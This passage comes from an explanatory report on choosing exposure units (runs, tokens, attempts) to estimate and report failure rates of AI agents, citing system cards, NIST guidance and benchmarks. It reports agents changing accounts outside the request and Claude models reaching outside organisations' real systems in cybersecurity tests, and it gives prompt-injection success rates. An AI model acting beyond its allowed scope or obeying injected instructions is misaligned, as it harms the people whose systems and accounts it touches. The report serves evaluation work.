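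The pilot's estimated slope is 0.9, where 0 would mean that run length makes no difference to failures and 1 would mean that tripling the length triples them. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.75, so the evaluator can say that longer runs fail more often, but not that failures grow exactly in proportion to length. The evaluator should therefore give the measured rate for each length instead of extending the per-token rate to runs of 500 calls.

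#### The interval

The intervals above assume that failures are independent. To check this, the evaluator divides the original 4,000 runs into eight weekly batches of 500, which have 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0 and 3 failures. The dispersion (the variance of these counts divided by their mean) is 1.7. With eight batches, independent failures would give a value above about 2.0 only one time in twenty. The failures may therefore be independent, but the evidence is weak. A cautious evaluator would widen the interval to allow for the extra variation, which gives 0.8 to 5.0 failures per 1,000 runs.

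Repeating the same tasks can widen an interval much more. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports a 59% pass rate for GPT-6 Astra over 300 trials on 20 tasks. If those trials were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 53% to 65%. The published interval, which allows for the choice of tasks, runs from 43% to 74%, about as wide as 38 independent trials would give.

#### The published claim

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a reliability case before giving a system more autonomy. The case covers the system's intended function, its operating conditions, the definition of failure, and the evidence and its limits. It also needs a version number and an expiry date, because the evidence goes out of date.

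For the billing agent, the claim could read:

> From 3 August to 27 September 2026, version 3.1 of the agent changed an account outside the request in 8 of 4,000 test runs, or 2.0 per 1,000 (95% interval 0.8 to 5.0, widened for variation between weeks). The runs averaged 50 tool calls and 1.5 million tokens, and a quarter of them involved disputed bills. In an October pilot of 2,000 runs averaging 150 tool calls and 4.5 million tokens, the rate was 5.5 per 1,000 (2.7 to 9.8). We chose runs as the main unit before testing. These results expire on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions or tools change.

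### What existing guidance asks for

Existing guidance covers most of the ingredients of such a claim, but no single document brings them all together.

IEEE 1633, a recommended practice on software reliability from the engineers' professional body IEEE (2017), explains how to collect the data needed to assess and predict a program's reliability. Its planning steps include defining failures for the particular system and working out the operational profile, which testers of AI agents need just as much.

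The AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, adopts a definition of reliability as performing without failure "for a given time interval, under given conditions". Read literally, the interval is clock time, but an agent's evaluator has to decide whether it means days, steps or something else.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how to build assessments around an organisation's own needs. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to Pan and colleagues, the four stages are to state the objectives, construct the evaluation, apply the measurements and question the resulting evidence. An organisation could choose its exposure unit when constructing the evaluation and test that choice when questioning the evidence.

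Another draft, NIST AI 800-2, is more specific. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary guidance for testing language models and agents. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft's coverage of stopping conditions and of agents' budgets in tokens, time and cost, but criticises it for treating evaluation as a one-time activity and not discussing what should trigger a new test. An expiry date would be one such trigger.

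The International Network's guidance recommends that evaluators keep full logs, record the model version and settings, and report both uncertainty and how much the model reasons before answering. It also warns that the number of attempts affects results. But it has no rule for choosing a denominator, mentions token counts only as an example of metadata, and leaves agent evaluations mostly to other documents.

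Proposals from researchers go further. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that all agent evaluations report the exact model, its reasoning budget, repeated trials, costs, delays, human interventions and the severity of failures, plus duration and interruptions for long-running agents. Bouke's standard is closer to a failure rate because it treats the budget as the exposure. However, none of the 102 evaluations he audited published everything needed to estimate the hazards he defines.

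### What developers and testers report now

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities and risks. These cards and related reports contain many numbers, but often do not fully state the exposure behind each one.

#### Runs in which the failure was possible

The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models reached the real systems of outside organisations. This is unusually good reporting because it gives both the number of incidents and the number of runs. The rate is 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 6.2.

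The denominator may still be too large. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment that had live internet access, and runs without it could not have failed in this way. If a tenth of the runs had access, the rate among those runs would be 21 per 100,000. The three incidents also shared a cause, so the interval is probably too narrow. Predicting the next incident would require knowing both how often testers misconfigure environments and how agents behave in misconfigured ones.

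*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) handles a similar problem well. The researchers plant hazards in an agent's surroundings and report the share of runs in which the text of each hazard reached the agent, so a reader can tell agents that handled a hazard safely from agents that never met it.

#### One attempt or several

OpenAI reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, in two units. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts. Instead, it kept failing most of the tasks it had failed on the first attempt. A reader who had only the first-attempt rate and assumed independent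 attempts would have greatly overestimated what an attacker could gain by retrying.

The unit matters just as much for attacks on the model itself. Digital Applied (2026) reports a 0.41% success rate against Claude Fable 5 for prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. The test used 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times would succeed in about 56% of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the same attacker would succeed in only 0.41% of them.

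#### Risk without a rate

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) correctly warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Reporting the number of test runs would let readers judge how much the result does establish. By the rule of three, 4,000 runs without a failure would put the 95% upper confidence limit at about 0.75 failures per 1,000 runs of the same kind and length.

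In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raises its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A verbal rating is reasonable because nobody has observed such an event, so any numerical rate would be mostly guesswork. But a reader cannot tell whether "low" refers to a year, a model's lifetime or some amount of use. Specifying this would make the next card easier to compare with this one.

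### Picking the flattering unit

An evaluator who calculates several failure rates can publicise whichever makes a product look best. In *Incident-Arena*, for example, GPT-6 Astra failed 41% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 46%, but Opus 5.5 left 26% of the tracked actions in those trials undone, against 30% for Astra. Each developer could truthfully advertise the lower failure rate by choosing trials or actions as the unit, although differences this small may be due to chance.

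Naming the main unit before testing removes most of the freedom to choose it after seeing the results. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they begin work with the model. The preregistration should include the main unit and the reason for choosing it. The final report should still give the rates in the other units, so that readers can check whether the ranking depends on the unit.

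Preregistration does not stop a developer from choosing a unit that favors its model. A developer that already knows its model writes few tokens could commit in advance to failures per run, and one whose model writes many could commit to failures per token. Readers should therefore check whether the stated reason for the unit fits the decision the rate is meant to inform. If the main unit turns out to be a poor one, as runs did in the billing pilot, the evaluator should keep the original rate in the report, add the better one and explain the change.

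### Tests too small to separate the units

Many tests will have too few failures to show which unit is best. If the energy company could do only 500 longer runs, the per-token rate would predict 3 failures and the other rate 1. Even if the per-token prediction were right, the pilot would have two or fewer failures about 42% of the time, too few to tell the two rates apart.

The evaluator should then report the range across the plausible units. Without a pilot, the per-run interval for the longer runs is 0.9 to 3.9 failures per 1,000 and the per-token interval is 2.6 to 11.8, so the range to report is 0.9 to 11.8. This range is wide, but it may be enough for the decision. A company that could tolerate 20 wrong changes per 1,000 runs can go ahead, while one that could tolerate only 5 needs more evidence.

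A company in the second position could also limit each run to the length that the evaluator tested, for instance by splitting long billing histories into several runs. The two rates would then give the same risk for each run. But the company would have three times as many runs, so it would need to count failures per customer to find out whether splitting the work had made it safer.
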